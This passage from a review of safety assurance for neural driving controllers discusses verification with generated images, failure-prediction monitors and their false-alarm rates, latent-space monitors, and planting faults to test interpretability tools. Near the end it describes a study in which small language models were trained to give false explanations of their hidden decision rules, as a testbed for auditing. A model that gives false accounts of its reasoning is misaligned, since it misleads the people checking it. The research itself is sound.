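In the researchers' driving benchmark, a simulated car must stop before reaching an obstacle. They divided starting distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells.

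| Image generator | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing GAN, grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The best earlier method left 38% of the cells undecided with the grey images. Most of the many crashes are not the controller's fault. Full braking slows this car at 7.93 metres per second squared, which is not enough to avoid the obstacle from nearly a third of the starting states.

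For the colour results, the researchers replaced the benchmark's original distance-estimating network with a simpler one because proofs about the original were too slow. The simpler network's average error was 0.38 m, against 0.17 m for the original. They also acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate [the image generator] to the camera it replaces." Their proofs would be good evidence about how the controller handles a stated range of distances, speeds and lighting if someone could show that the generated images match the camera's closely enough. So far they have trained and tested the generator only on simulated frames.

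### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

A car could instead slow down or hand over control when it detects a frame unlike its training data. The VAE of Amini and colleagues flagged night scenes as unusual, but flagging an unusual image is easier than predicting that the car is about to fail.

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the harder task. Their tool, SelfOracle, reconstructs each camera frame with an autoencoder and measures the error. It fits a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and uses it to set an alarm threshold that normal frames should exceed at a chosen rate. Stocco and Calzana then ran three steering networks in a simulator with rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, and counted how often an alarm came before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the results for the VAE version, per window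 of about three seconds.

| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The fitted distribution works well in normal conditions, but false alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows still mean roughly one a minute, and 0.2% means one every 25 minutes. In changed conditions, the false alarm rates are well above the chosen ones, and only about 30% of the alarms came before a failure. *DeepGuard* (2021) reports a similar pattern. Its VAE monitor predicted 80% of failures, but its false alarm rate was 13.4% at a threshold meant to allow 5%. An assessor could use such rates only for the conditions in which they were measured.

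How early a monitor can warn of a failure also matters. SelfOracle still gave useful warnings six seconds ahead, but Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be because the weather on their tracks got worse gradually. *MarMot* (2023) tested several monitors, including SelfOracle's autoencoders, on a small physical rover. When the researchers allowed for even a short delay between the alarm and the failure, all the monitors did much worse at predicting failures caused by external anomalies.

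A monitor can also create a hazard. In SMIRK, an autoencoder can block braking when the object in the image doesn't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. A false alarm cancels braking for a real person. SMIRK doesn't re-evaluate rejected objects, so later, clearer frames can't correct the mistake. The developers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 m, a distance a car covers in about half a second at 70 km/h, where its results were "highly unreliable".

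#### House numbers that look familiar

Monitors of this kind rely on a generative model assigning low probability to unfamiliar images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a VAE and two other types of generative model on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. All three assigned higher probability to the house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. One model needed an average of 3.46 bits to encode each colour value in the new animal and vehicle photographs and 2.39 bits in the house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher probability.

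A simplified case shows how smooth images near the average can score better than real ones. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, each varying independently around mid-grey according to a normal distribution. The squared deviations of a typical image, in units of the variance, add up to about 1,000. A plain grey image has no deviation, so its probability density is about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical image, even though it would practically never occur.

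On the road, the equivalent might be dense fog or a dirty lens, which leaves little detail to reconstruct. Nalisnick and colleagues' result doesn't prove that SelfOracle would miss fog, because they measured probability and SelfOracle measures reconstruction error. But it does mean that developers have to test a monitor on each kind of unfamiliar scene instead of assuming it will detect them all.

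#### Do latents add anything to the outputs?

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether a monitor needs latents at all. They studied VAD, the planner whose paths depend heavily on the car's own speed, on 5,119 recorded frames. One monitor received 512 of VAD's planning latents, and another received only the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path, which are all visible from outside. Each monitor's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5.

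| Failure to predict | Latents | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path touches the road boundary when the driver's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Path comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

The latents predict failures well on their own, which earlier studies might have reported as a success, but they add nothing measurable to information the car already has. This holds even in the last two rows, which involve road boundaries and other road users that the outside monitor can't observe, so it isn't just because the distance from the human's path depends on the planned path. Flagging unfamiliar camera features did no better than guessing (0.500) at predicting either large path errors or collisions.

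Speed may account for part of the outside monitor's success, because the same timing error puts a faster car further from the human's path. Advani and colleagues used simple monitors and recorded drives, so a better monitor might still extract more from the latents. They also tested a network that draws lane maps, where unfamiliar features did predict errors (0.729). But a monitor given only the network's output (0.825) again did better than one given its latents (0.780).

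### Planting faults to test the tools

The remaining use of latents is to find faults before the car leaves the test track. No published study appears to show a latent method predicting a driving failure that ordinary testing had missed. Chen and colleagues used decoded maps to explain collisions after they happened, and Tao and colleagues tried to prevent crashes they already knew about. Removing three features raised GTRS's driving score, but nobody had identified a fault in those features beforehand.

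The suspected link between waiting cars and GTRS's traffic-light score would make a good first test case, but one success would not give a detection rate. To measure one, researchers need to plant faults in many controllers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this for language models by training 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. In one scenario, a model is given ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it, but only one to four of the facts matter. Some models learned to give their true reasons, some learned to give false ones, and some were not trained to explain themselves.

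A separate language model then acted as the investigator. It received ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted the model's other answers. The table shows the percentage of those predictions that were correct.

| Extra information | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
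| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching, which traces the answer back to the parts of the input that produced it, helped by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. When a model's explanations of its own answers were truthful, asking for its reason worked best.

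The investigator's accuracy understates how much the better tools revealed. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the score for identifying which facts mattered from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but the investigator still often got the exact thresholds wrong. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have done poorly because they were made for the original language model and may lack features for rules that the researchers added later. An SAE trained on a driving planner could do better. But these rules were short and used clearly labelled facts, so they should have been easier to find than a fault in a planner that receives millions of pixels.

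Researchers could extend the planted-patch experiment by Safaei and colleagues to driving by training a few dozen controllers with different faults, such as braking for pedestrians only when the car in front is also braking. Each fault would have to be rare enough for the controller to pass a standard set of road scenarios. They would also include some sound controllers to measure false positives.

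Two teams would then receive the same controllers and the same budget for simulated driving, but only one would have access to the latents. Both would predict where each controller will fail, and closed-loop runs would test their predictions. The team without latents is as important as the other because, in both Zhong and colleagues' study and the VAD study, information from outside the model was enough to achieve most of the result.

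The test needn't be large. If a method found all 29 faults planted in a test, an assessor could be 95% confident that it detects more than 90% of faults of that kind, because 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the assessor should treat this rate as optimistic.

### What an assessor could accept today

Latent methods are already acceptable for choosing what to test. If a decoded map or a feature suggests that a controller ignores cyclists at dusk, engineers can test whether it does. A failed test goes into the safety case whether or not the explanation that led to it was faithful, and a wrong suggestion wastes only some testing time. The crashes that Akinwande and colleagues found with generated images can also guide testing, since engineers can repeat them in the full simulator or on a track.

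An assessor could also accept a monitor as an additional safeguard if its detection and false-alarm rates are measured in the conditions where the car will drive. If a car would otherwise fail once in 1,000 hours, a monitor that predicts 77% of failures would leave one unpredicted failure in about 4,300 hours. That assumes failures on the road resemble those in the test and that the car can always stop safely after a warning. The developer should also show that the monitor does better than one based on the car's speed and planned path. After an update, a monitor trained on the planner's latents needs retraining, while one that uses only camera images just needs its detection rate measured again.

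A proof about generated images can support a narrow claim about the controller if the safety case names the generator and gives separate evidence that its images match the camera's. It can't support the claim that the car is safe on the road. An assessor also shouldn't accept a latent variable named "pedestrian" as proof that the car detects pedestrians, or require less road testing because engineers searched the latents and found no faults. Until someone measures how many faults such a search misses, finding none could mean either that the controller is sound or that the method can't find its faults.
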